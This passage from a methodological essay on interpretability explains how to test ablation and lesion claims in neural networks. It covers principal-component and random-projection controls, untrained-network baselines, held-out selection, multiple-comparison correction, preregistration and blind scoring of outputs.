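| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 49.4 | 29.1 | 100 |

*Percentage of problems whose language the original classifier identified after removal of each subspace. Guessing gives about 9 percent.*

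The original classifier's failure is not evidence that the researchers had isolated language. Removing the principal components disrupted the classifier about as much as removing the two language subspaces in Qwen2.5-7B, and more in Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B. With only random subspaces for comparison, the language subspaces would seem to contain the information the classifier uses in three of the four models. Retrained classifiers still identified the language after the removals, so none of the subspaces contained all the information about it.

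The researchers also weakened the language subspaces in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and strengthened them in later layers while the model read mathematics problems. They had reason to expect better reasoning, because an earlier study had suggested that differences between languages interfere with it. The best-scoring setting raised accuracy from 62.80 to 65.75 percent but lowered the share of answers in the requested language from 99.82 to 80.58 percent, so the model may have done better by switching to a language in which it reasons well.

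As a control, the researchers left the activations alone and replaced the prompt's worked examples and answer cue with English versions, keeping the problem in its original language. Averaged over nine languages, this raised accuracy by 1.78 points and lowered the share of answers in the requested language by 64.71 points. Because changing the prompt can produce a similar gain, the gain from removing language information is weak evidence that this information had been hindering the model's reasoning. Only one setting clearly kept the requested language while improving accuracy. It used a single direction, but the researchers chose it from 37 settings on the same problems they used to evaluate it.

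### What a tie with principal components means

If removing principal components does as much damage as removing the target subspace, the amount of damage isn't evidence that the labels or probes found a special subspace. The model may still use the claimed content, because the principal components may contain it. A concept that strongly affects activations will often appear among the directions of greatest variance, which can be found without labels.

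How much of the content being tested the principal components contain depends on the text researchers use to compute them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the text was the same problems in eleven languages, so language was bound to be a major source of variation. In two of the models, the components captured 26.5 and 34.6 percent of the differences between translations of new problems, slightly more than the subspace built from language averages did. Components computed from English text alone would probably contain less information about a text's language, and would better test whether any high-variance directions can disrupt the classifier. Components of task-relevant tokens have the same problem as the multilingual ones. They are a severe baseline partly because they are likely to include the content being tested.

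When two lesions have similar effects, measuring the overlap between their subspaces can help explain why. In GPT-2 small, lesioning Wang's selected directions and lesioning the top principal components destroyed similar amounts of the induction gain, but the overlap between the two planes was only about 0.04. The components' effect is therefore very unlikely to have come from the selected directions. General damage is a more plausible explanation, since lesioning the components harmed performance on ordinary text far more. In Pythia-6.9B the overlap was about 0.38, so the two lesions had more in common.

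When the overlap is large, researchers can divide the target. Suppose a target direction t consists of a principal component p and a perpendicular remainder q:

t = 0.8p + 0.6q

The overlap is 0.8² = 0.64. If removing q alone causes most of the damage that removing t causes, the effect of t does not depend on its resemblance to the principal component p. If removing q does nothing, the effect probably depends on p, but p might matter either because it carries the claimed concept or because later layers need a signal of that size. Removing p again cannot distinguish these explanations, but changing the value along p to one that stands for a different answer can, as in the experiment with the 42-character line.

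A target subspace may be important even if removing it does less damage than removing the top principal components, because those components account for the most variance possible at that rank. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, the target accounts for 8 percent of the variance and the top ten components for 50 percent. If removing either one lowered accuracy on the claimed task by 30 points, the equal damage would favour the claim that the target has a special role, because the target accounts for less than a sixth as much variance. This assumes that removing a control subspace with 8 percent of the variance did much less harm.

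## Testing whether content or a mere bottleneck produces a capability

A module may matter because of what it has learned, or only because information has to pass through it. Deleting the module can't separate these explanations, because it removes both the learned content and the channel. Researchers can separate them by replacing the module with a fixed projection of the same inputs to the same number of outputs, which keeps the channel open but contains nothing the module learned.

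Suppose a module turns 500 activations into 20 numbers, which the later layers, called the reader here, use to name the animal in a photograph. A random projection also produces 20 numbers, by multiplying the activations by a matrix of random numbers. A PCA projection uses the top 20 principal components to choose what to let through, rather than what to remove as in subspace lesions. PCA is usually the harder baseline to beat, as it was for lesions, although it uses no information about animals.

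### Why random projections keep information

To project a vector h from d dimensions to k, researchers fill a k-by-d matrix R with independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution and compute

h̃ = Rh/√k

William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that such maps can nearly preserve distances. For N points and a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, a random projection to

k = O(ε⁻² log N)

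dimensions will, with high probability, keep the distance between every pair of points u and v within a factor of 1 ± ε:

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖ũ − ṽ‖ ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖

The symbol O means "up to a constant factor". The original number of dimensions, d, does not appear.

Each entry of R(u − v) is a random number whose square averages ‖u − v‖². The squared distance after projection is the mean of k such squares, so on average it equals the original squared distance, with a relative standard deviation of √(2/k). With k = 128, this is 12.5 percent, or about 6 percent for the distance itself. Two photographs with very different activations will therefore stay far apart, and a reader can learn to distinguish them, although none of the 128 numbers means anything by itself.

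Sometimes the projection loses nothing at all. Suppose every activation is a multiple of one vector, a = z·(1, 2, 2), and the random projection has a single row, (0.5, −1, 2). Its output is c = (0.5 − 2 + 4)z = 2.5z, so a reader can divide by 2.5 and recover the whole activation. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, derive the general case. If the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace with basis U, and the random matrix P has at least m rows, then

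a = U(PU)⁺c

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised form of matrix inverse. Real activations may lie near a curved surface of low dimension instead. For these, the number of outputs needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension, but only with the logarithm of d.

### Retraining the reader

A reader trained on the module's outputs cannot use a projection's outputs, whatever they contain. Suppose the module outputs (2, 5), where the first number measures an animal's stripes and the second measures its size. A substitute that outputs (5, 2) supplies the same information, but the reader would interpret the size value as the stripe value. A random projection mixes the two numbers, so the reader would misinterpret those as well. If researchers left the reader frozen, its failure would look like proof that the learned content mattered.

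Researchers should retrain the reader in every arm of the experiment, including the arms with the intact module and with no module, using the same data and the same amount of training. Otherwise, a difference in score could come from the extra training that some arms received.

Retraining also changes what a substitution test measures, as it did for DETR's encoder. The test shows whether a reader could reach the same score without the module's learned content, but not whether the finished network relies on that content.

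### Interpreting the scores

Suppose the network scores 85 with the module, 50 without it and 83 with a random projection in its place. The share of the loss that the substitute recovers is

(substitute − removed) / (intact − removed) = (83 − 50)/(85 − 50) = 94%

The lesion lowered the score by 35 points, but a random projection, which had learned nothing, restored 33 of them. This suggests that the ability depends on the channel itself. The module may still have learned something, because the random projection may pass on the same content in scrambled form. But the 35-point loss is no longer evidence that the module's learned content produces the ability.

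Another network again scores 85 intact and 50 with the module removed, but it scores 52 with the random projection and 60 with PCA. The substitutes recover 6 and 29 percent of the loss. Even PCA, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, falls 25 points short of the intact score, which suggests that the module's learned content matters. The gap could also come from nonlinearity, because both projections are linear and the module may not be. If the task depends on whether exactly one of two features is present, a linear reader will fail with any linear projection. Researchers can test this by substituting an untrained copy of the module, which has the same nonlinear steps but random weights.

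A random projection that scores 68 is harder to interpret because it recovers only about half of the loss. The module's content may account for the other half, but 20 random numbers may also be too few to hold the information the reader uses, or the reader may be too simple to decode them. Researchers can test for these limits by using a larger projection or a more powerful reader. If a random projection to 40 numbers scores 84, the module's contribution was to compress the information into 20. If a more powerful reader recovers the rest of the loss, the module's contribution was to put the information in a form that a simple reader could use. Both are real functions, but neither shows that the module supplies knowledge the reader could not get elsewhere. That stronger claim becomes more plausible if neither change raises the score. As with random lesions, each test should be repeated with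 several random projections.

### Random projections of real activations

In *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025) projected the final activations of three trained networks to fewer dimensions. They froze the networks and trained a new linear classifier in every condition, including the one with full activations. The "learned" projection started with the same values as the random projection and was then trained together with the classifier.

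| Network and task | Dimensions | Full activations | Random | PCA | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 kinds of picture | 2,048 to 128 | 82.40 | 80.19 | 81.21 | 80.51 |
| ViT-B/16, 100 kinds of picture | 768 to 64 | 94.02 | 93.28 | 93.98 | 93.42 |
| BERT, relation between two sentences | 768 to 64 | 83.74 | 83.64 | 83.70 | 83.98 |

*Percentage of correct answers.*

The random projections lost at most 2.2 points. The experiment used one random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance, but a learned projection could clearly add little. A researcher who inserted a learned 64-number module at the end of the image transformer, ViT-B/16, could report 93 percent accuracy with it and about 1 percent, the level of guessing, without it, even though what the module learned would account for almost none of the difference.

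This probably depends on the layer and the task. By the last layer, a trained classifier has grouped the examples by class, so even a crude projection keeps the classes apart. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov point out that more dimensions may be needed for intermediate layers and for tasks with more possible answers than the network has dimensions, such as predicting the next token.

### Concepts in name only

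The same problem affects models that researchers build to be understandable. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first scores an image for named concepts such as "yellow belly", and a simple classifier then identifies the species of bird from these scores alone. A post-hoc version adds the bottleneck to a trained network by learning to compute the concept scores from the network's activations. The concept labels usually come from a separate set of images or from another model that labels images.

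Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the concept scores with random projections. They froze the projections and trained only the final linear classifier, on four image datasets, including CIFAR-100 and photographs of 200 bird species. As they added random projections, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Models with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random projections. A linear decoder also recovered the original activations more accurately as the number of random projections grew, as the theory predicts.

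High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a score called "yellow belly" measures yellow bellies. To test directly whether scores match their names, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of coloured, textured shapes whose true concepts they knew. They compared a retrained classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concept scores are right.

| Training of the concept scores | Concepts correct | Retrained classifier | Fixed rule |
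|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, visually different images | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

*Percentages. Guessing among the 36 classes gives about 3 percent. The last three rows use models that label images automatically.*

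The retrained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, even where the concept scores were badly wrong. A frozen reader is the right choice here because the claim is that each score means what its name suggests, though it would be a mistake in a substitution test. The frozen reader's failure does not show that the information is missing, since the retrained classifier could recover it.

In the last row, 85 percent of the concept scores were correct, but the fixed rule was right only 4 percent of the time. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any given image, so a labeller that keeps marking concepts as absent can be right about most of them and still miss the ones that identify the class.

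The row with random errors shows that bad labels are not always harmful. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive that training on incorrect labels pulls the concept scores away from the correct solution in proportion to

E[(label − truth) × activation]

Labelling errors unrelated to the activations cancel out over many images, but systematic errors do not. For example, if the labelling model outputs "boat" for every image containing water, the "boat" score will partly measure water.

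These results also affect how to interpret lesions. If a user sets "yellow belly" to zero and the model's answer changes, then the model uses that number, but researchers need a separate test to establish that the number represents yellow bellies.

### The width of a set of features

Wider components can also look more important because they have room for more information. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used regression to predict the activations of speech and text models from known properties of the input, such as its sounds, grammar and words. They then removed one set of properties at a time, refitted the regression, and measured how much less of the variance in the activations it explained. This shows what information the activations contain, but because it lesions the regression rather than the model, it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

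Shen and colleagues described words with 100 numbers and sounds with 25. To see how much this difference mattered, they reduced the word description to its leading principal components for one speech model. With 25 components, the word description kept about 57 percent of its contribution on average, and with 10 it kept about 29 percent. They conclude that a substantial part of the contribution reflects the number of dimensions.

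Dropping 75 dimensions also discards information about words, so this test alone cannot separate the effect of width from that of content. A parallel experiment on sounds and speakers kept the width but scrambled the content by shuffling a set of properties among the samples. Shuffling increased the unexplained variance by almost as much as removing the properties did, so extra numbers without the right content seem to contribute almost nothing. Width still limits how much content a set of properties can supply, which is a good reason to compare sets only at equal width.

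### Untrained networks

Researchers can also randomize the weights of the whole network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Their standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for a version of BERT with random weights. A probe trained on its activations for 300 film reviews predicted better than chance whether a review was positive.

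If a method finds as much in an untrained network as in a trained one, the input and the architecture are enough to explain the finding. Random layers, like random projections, preserve much of the information in the words. The finding is therefore not evidence that training created the mechanism, though the trained network might still use that information.

Milder scrambling can narrow down the explanation. Researchers can randomise a single block of layers to test whether its learned weights matter, or use a partly trained copy to see when in training the finding appears. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such tests a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network and may all fail on an untrained one.

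### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Sparse autoencoders are a common tool for finding concepts that a network spreads over many units. They rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The encoder computes the latents z, most of which are zero for any given x, and the decoder holds the directions d. To judge whether a latent is interpretable, researchers have a language model describe the text that activates it, then test whether a language model can predict from that description where the latent is active.

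In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. In another control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The descriptions then did little better than chance.

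The difference between the two controls suggests that the good scores come from latents that track individual words. A model with random weights still gives the word "dog" the same starting vector each time, and its layers do not erase the difference between "dog" and other words. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent that is active for "dog", and such a latent is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models this number tended to grow in later layers, while latents in the random models mostly responded to one token or a few. This measure separated trained from random models where the description scores did not. But it does not measure abstraction by itself, because latents in the noise control also responded to many tokens.

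Earlier researchers had found the opposite. In one-layer transformers, description scores distinguished trained from random models well, and autoencoders extracted much more structure about chess from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap between trained and random models among the smallest models they tested. They suggest that chess differs from language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way a particular word is.

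A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated descriptions. This explanation seems right, so the latents of trained networks may still include things the networks learned, although a high description score does not show that an autoencoder has found them.

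### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They first tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with some directions appearing far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well even when most of its content is wrong.

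They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with either the encoder or the decoder fixed at random values. In a third version, the decoder's directions could change but had to stay close to their random starting values.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Identifying a concept from one latent | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
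| Decoder close to random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Encoder random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

*Averages of three runs on one layer. Guessing gives 0.5 in the third column.*

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained autoencoders on the standard tests. For editing, this depends on the baseline. The editing score averages two rates, how often the targeted fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The fully trained autoencoder scores 0.22 above that level, while the one with a random decoder scores only 0.06 above it.

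The version with a nearly random decoder does match the trained one, but it is not free of learned content. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A direction that starts at r, perpendicular to some real feature f, can therefore move to

0.8r + 0.6f

which has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which allows at most 0.31 of f, the editing score fell only to 0.681. That is still well above the score for a fully random decoder. A little learned content seems to go a long way on this test, which supports the complaint that the test does not demand much.

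The description scores need similar caution because they depend on when each latent is active, which the encoder determines. A fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the one with a nearly random decoder scored 0.88, but the encoder had trained normally in both. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

Across three sets of activations from two language models, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better at identifying concepts in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. The other comparisons should not be treated as ties, because each arm had only three runs and the tests may be too noisy to reveal a difference. Chanin audited a widely used set of tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found two that researchers should stop using. The others varied more between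 repeated runs and distinguished less well between autoencoders than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on autoencoders.

### Scrambled content in language agents

A language agent is a model that chooses actions, often with the help of a written memory, plan or description of itself. If it does better with a memory, the reason may be the extra text or its format rather than its content. Researchers can test this by giving the agent a memory from a different situation. If the agent does just as well, the content did not produce the benefit.

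Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, had models choose among six responses, such as taking option A, deferring or vetoing. One field in the prompt determined the correct choice. With the full prompt, or with that field alone, two models were right every time. They were right at most 20.8 percent of the time when the prompt contained only information about which actions were usual, and 3.3 percent when it contained only the surrounding context. When the field came from another event, accuracy fell to 0.8 percent in one model and 1.7 percent in the other.

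The near-zero scores show that the models used the field, but they overstate how much a model loses without it. The first model followed the misplaced field in 95.8 percent of cases and the second in 53.3 percent, so the scrambled content was misleading them, a problem Li and Janson call spoofing. In a separate experiment on four open models, removing the structured fields lowered accuracy by 0.550 on average, while supplying fields from another event lowered it by 0.895. The difference of 0.345 is an estimate of the additional harm done by wrong information. Researchers who scramble a module's content should therefore also test removing it.

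The decisive field contained a code for the correct action, so the perfect scores show only that the models follow an explicit instruction that belongs to the current event. Using a memory that merely implies the right action would be harder.

### Shortcuts in the input

Even if a system passes an untrained-network check, its correct answers may come from a shortcut. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks and asked what each network had been trained to do. Ten of the networks were untrained, and Claude identified all ten, so it was not inventing a purpose for random numbers.

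However, Claude's answers about trained networks often didn't depend on what the networks had learned. Kundu trained three language models, one on English, one on Python code and one on Japanese in Roman letters. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, so a test of the English model alone would have given a perfect score. On simple control tasks, Claude named the task whose usual numbers of inputs and outputs matched the network's in 47 of 56 runs. Kundu had padded the networks to a common shape to prevent this, but the first common shape matched the network for one of the tasks, landing a spacecraft.

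Shape cannot explain the results for Atari games, because all four of those networks had 128 inputs and 18 outputs, and Claude still named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. This kind of shortcut check changes the network while keeping its shape fixed. If the answer stays the same, the shape or a prior guess is enough to explain it, but if the answer changes to match the new network, something in the weights must be responsible.

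Kundu also checked whether a capability had a simpler cause. Claude edited the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, after up to 50 test runs on practice problems, and raised its score on mathematics problems from 6.7 to 58.1 percent. Part of the edit rescaled the model's output to make its word choices more random, which can help a model that tends to repeat itself. This rescaling alone raised the score to between 20.9 and 22.1 percent, so a change with no mathematical content accounts for nearly a third of the gain. Most of the rest came from changing how readily the model wrote "Wait" or ended its reasoning. On a test of following instructions, the rescaling alone produced nearly all of the improvement.

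## Blind selection and blind scoring

Even a well-matched control can mislead if researchers choose the target after seeing the test results, or if raters know which answers came from the lesioned model. "Blind ablation" has no settled meaning. Here it means that researchers fix the target before they see the test results, or that raters score outputs without knowing which lesion produced them. It could also mean removing parts without regard to their function, as Roll and colleagues did when they worked through seven kinds of weight matrix layer by layer.

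### How choosing the largest effect creates one

Suppose a model has 100 heads and none of them matters for a task. Removing a head still changes a few answers for better or worse, so the measured losses scatter around zero, say with a standard deviation of 1 point.

1. The average loss over all 100 heads is about 0.
2. The largest of 100 independent, normally distributed losses averages 2.5 points, so one head looks important.
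3. On new prompts, the expected loss from removing that head is 0.

Random controls don't help if researchers test them on the same prompts they used to choose the head. If they chose the head because lesioning it did the most damage on those prompts, lesioning any other head can't do more, so the rank test will always give its smallest possible p-value.

The bias remains when some heads do matter. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives its size for systems that keep the best-looking of several changes to themselves, and the same formula applies to heads:

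overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured effects, κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal values as there are effects (2.5 for 100), and h² is the share of the variance that reflects real differences. If real differences and noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point, then σ = 1.41 and h² = 0.5. With 100 heads, removing the top-scoring head will seem to do about 3.5 points more damage than removing an average head, but only half of that difference is real.

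Selection can also create false specificity. If researchers choose heads because removing them hurts arithmetic, and then compare arithmetic with reading on the same data, chance has inflated the drop in arithmetic performance but not the drop in reading performance.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned brain researchers against "double dipping", which means using the same data to select what to test and to test it. To demonstrate the problem, they used all their data to select voxels, the small cubes that make up a brain scan. They then split the data and tried to decode which of two tasks a person was doing and what kind of object the person was looking at. Accuracy was above 90 percent for both, where guessing would give 50, but they got equivalent results from random numbers. When they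 selected voxels using independent data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75 percent for the kind of object.

They also simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then compared A with B on the same data. The false difference between A and B was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations.

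Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since some of the distortions may have been small or unimportant to those claims. Rubinov (2023) estimates in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* that circular reasoning affected more than three thousand studies in a decade, but uses the term more broadly, for analyses that present existing knowledge as a discovery.

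### Separate data for selection and testing

The remedy is to choose the target on one set of prompts and test it on another. For *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang divided 200 copying problems in half before measuring any lesion. Huang used the first half to find the five heads whose individual removal did the most damage. On the second half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads in 1,000 random sets of five and 0.051 for heads in 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected heads. No control set did as much damage as the selected heads.

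The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was weaker. Removing them harmed copying by 0.139 more than it harmed arithmetic, compared with 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). Huang then ran one larger test, with its size fixed in advance at 500 problems. The difference shrank to 0.056 and p rose to 0.274. Repeating the test until p fell below 0.05 would have been another form of selection.

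New prompts are a weak test if they share names and sentence patterns with the old ones. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied a phase early in training when models completing indirect-object sentences prefer the repeated name to the right one. They used one set of prompts to pick out heads that seemed to cause the error, ranked those heads on a second set, and then fixed the list. They calculated replacement values from a third set, which shared no names or templates with the prompts for the final test. Replacing the heads' outputs moved the preference toward the right name in all four models. On a stricter measure, which also required the preference for the right name over an unrelated one to increase, the confidence interval excluded zero in only two models.

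Researchers should also choose the controls without looking at how much damage removing them does, or they may pick unusually harmless ones. *ObserverBench* (2026) matched each of eight selected heads with a control from the same layer, based on attention and output size. On 256 new prompts, removing the selected heads did much more damage than removing the controls.

### Circuits that change with the data

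A held-out test can confirm that a set of parts matters, but another sample of prompts might have led researchers to a different set. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated automatic circuit searches on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, across three tasks and three language models. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561, about the score of two 20-connection circuits that share 14 connections (14/26 = 0.54).

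Changing the search settings could matter even more. In one model, combining scores differently and using a different replacement value produced a circuit with an index of only 0.086 with the typical circuit. That model's circuits had between 3 and 33 connections, so a few borderline connections can change the index a lot. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the index over at least 100 resamples and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

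*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduced a search method whose circuits were at least as stable across samples as those of the leading method. But better estimation did not remove differences between sentence templates. When GPT-2 small matched verbs to singular or plural subjects, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits hardly overlapped. A circuit averaged over both groups might describe neither, so a claim about a circuit should name the templates it covers. Méloux and colleagues found more stability under paraphrasing, with an average index of 0.799, but they did not paraphrase the prompts for the verb-matching task.

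### Choosing the metric, layer and strength

Researchers can also select among analyses. Three metrics, four layers and two lesion strengths give 24 ways to test one claim. If the component has no function and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent. Real tests overlap, which lowers the probability, but it can still be far above 5 percent.

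Researchers can reduce chance findings from multiple tests by naming a single main analysis in advance or by correcting for the number of tests. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tested whether a language model's activations distinguished risky prompts from harmless versions in 12 categories. The four smallest p-values were 0.0020, 0.0029, 0.0177 and 0.0406. They used Holm's method, which compares the smallest with 0.05/12 = 0.0042, the next with 0.05/11 = 0.0045 and the third with 0.05/10 = 0.0050, and stops at the first failure. Two categories passed, compared with four without the correction. The correction makes real differences easier to miss, especially here, where most categories had only ten pairs of prompts.

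If researchers search for the layer or strength at which the target lesion does the most damage, they should run the same search for every random lesion and compare the most damage each lesion does, so that the search doesn't favor the target.

A metric can mislead even when the analysis is fixed in advance. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) added a direction to models' activations to make the models prefer one label, such as "expected", over another, such as "taboo". They fixed the direction, layer, position and strength before testing. With the original answer letters, the preference for the intended label rose by 4.63. When they assigned the letters to different labels, the change ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, because the direction had largely favoured a letter rather than a meaning.

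Unrecorded choices can also change which components are lesioned. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), researchers tried to reconstruct their own selection of ten heads from the procedure in the paper and recovered only three. Correcting one discrepancy, in which layer was used as a reference, raised this to seven. They also discarded a run because the code that checked the lesion had switched the lesion off before the model wrote its answers.

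### Preregistration

Researchers preregister an ablation by recording the hypothesis, target and analysis before running the test. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gives the outcome of each analysis and labels it by when the researchers fixed its decision rule, which separates planned tests from exploratory ones. For *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), researchers added outcomes to the preregistration file without editing the rules, and recorded one result as "not shown".

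Preregistration is weaker protection in network experiments than in clinical trials, because a researcher can run the experiment privately before registering it. Huang's main experiment took 199 seconds on one computer. A test of the claim on another model, or on prompts written by someone else, would be harder to try in advance.

### Blind scoring of text

A program can score multiple-choice answers, but scoring open-ended text often requires judgement, which expectations can influence. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. To keep expectations from influencing the scores in a lesion study, researchers pool the outputs from all conditions, remove the labels and shuffle the texts. At least two raters then score the texts separately using a fixed written rubric, and learn which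 condition produced each text only after scoring.

Davide and Collovà used blind scoring in an ablation of Minerva-7B, an Italian–English model that often accepts false assumptions in questions such as "How many inhabitants does London, the capital of France, have?" They took 25 wrong answers for which they could still read the right word from the model's activations. For each one, they removed the direction for the false word and had the model answer again, then did the same with a random direction. Two people scored the 50 new answers without knowing which lesion had produced them.

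The raters agreed on 84 percent of the answers from the target lesion when deciding whether each was corrected. Cohen's kappa adjusts this for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One rater counted 13 of the 25 answers as corrected and the other counted 11. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on (13/25)(11/25) + (12/25)(14/25) = 50 percent of the answers, so κ = (0.84 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.68. With all five labels, κ was only 0.54, so the paper relies on the simpler distinction of whether an answer was corrected.

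After settling their disagreements by written rules, the raters counted 11 corrections from the target lesion and none from the random one. The target lesion also made three answers worse. The blinding may have been imperfect, because the target lesion changed 22 of the 25 answers and the random one changed seven. The labels included "unchanged", so raters probably compared each answer with the original and could have guessed that a changed answer came from the target lesion. Such guessing is a less likely explanation for the corrections because, in another control, removing the direction for the true word changed 12 answers, and an automatic check that tended to overcount corrections found none.

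### Language models as judges

Many researchers have a language model do the scoring because it can rate thousands of texts cheaply. They need to check its scores against human ratings on each criterion. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compared a model judge with human raters, who scored 1,200 texts without knowing their origin. The raters agreed sufficiently with the judge on fluency and on whether a text contained the intended concept, but less on whether it followed instructions. In 176 cases, the judge rated a text as strongly related to the instruction when the raters considered the relation weak. In Davide and Collovà's first round of scoring, a model judge used only three of the five labels and never marked an answer as worse, so they replaced it with a person. The count remained 11 corrections against none.

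The judge should also differ from the model under test, since the two might share biases. In *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) used GPT-5.2 Pro to score its own answers, which they list as a limitation. They had planned to use blinded human raters but did not use any in this test. A second judge can show which findings depend on the scorer. When Roll and colleagues used another model and then a simple program to score their lesioned models, the broad difference between attention and MLP lesions remained, but some individual symptoms changed.

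Even with the labels hidden, a judge may recognise which answers came from a damaged model. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that incoherent answers from altered models often contained words in capitals and lacked line breaks. A judge might mark such text down on every criterion, including those unrelated to the damage.

A fluency-matched control helps separate a lesion's effect on the measured behavior from its effect on fluency. Suppose a judge scores answers for language about experience, and researchers strengthen a random lesion until it makes the model's answers as disfluent as the target lesion does. The scores in this table are invented.

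| | Fluency | Language about experience |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90 | 60 |
| Target lesion | 70 | 30 |
| Random lesion of equal size | 88 | 57 |
| Random lesion of equal fluency | 70 | 40 |

The target lesion lowers the score by 27 points more than the random lesion of equal size does, but by only 10 points more than the random lesion that leaves the text equally fluent. The other 17 points could come from general damage to the text. But if the component's real function is to support fluent writing, matching on fluency will hide part of its effect.

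*ORBIT* (2026) describes a practical way to match the conditions, in which a judge scores only the coherence of answers and a binary search adjusts the strength of the intervention. A judge from another company gave similar coherence scores (r = 0.860). But agreement between models does not show that either is right. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two model judges agreed with experts on the fluency of summaries less often than chance would predict. This may be partly because the rubric penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

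### A protocol

A researcher could combine these safeguards as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the main metric, the comparison tasks and the result that would count against the claim.
2. Divide the prompts into a selection set and a test set with different names and templates.
3. Choose the component, layer, replacement value and lesion strength on the selection set. Repeat the search on at least 100 resamples and record how much the chosen parts overlap.
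4. Draw at least 99 random lesions, matched to the target in size and position, without looking at the damage they do. For open-ended text, set the strength of the fluency-matched lesions on the selection set.
5. Save the target, controls, code, scoring rubric and planned analysis in a dated public file.
6. Check that the code removes the intended part and that the lesion stays active while the model answers.
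7. Run the intact model, the target lesion and all the controls once on the test set.
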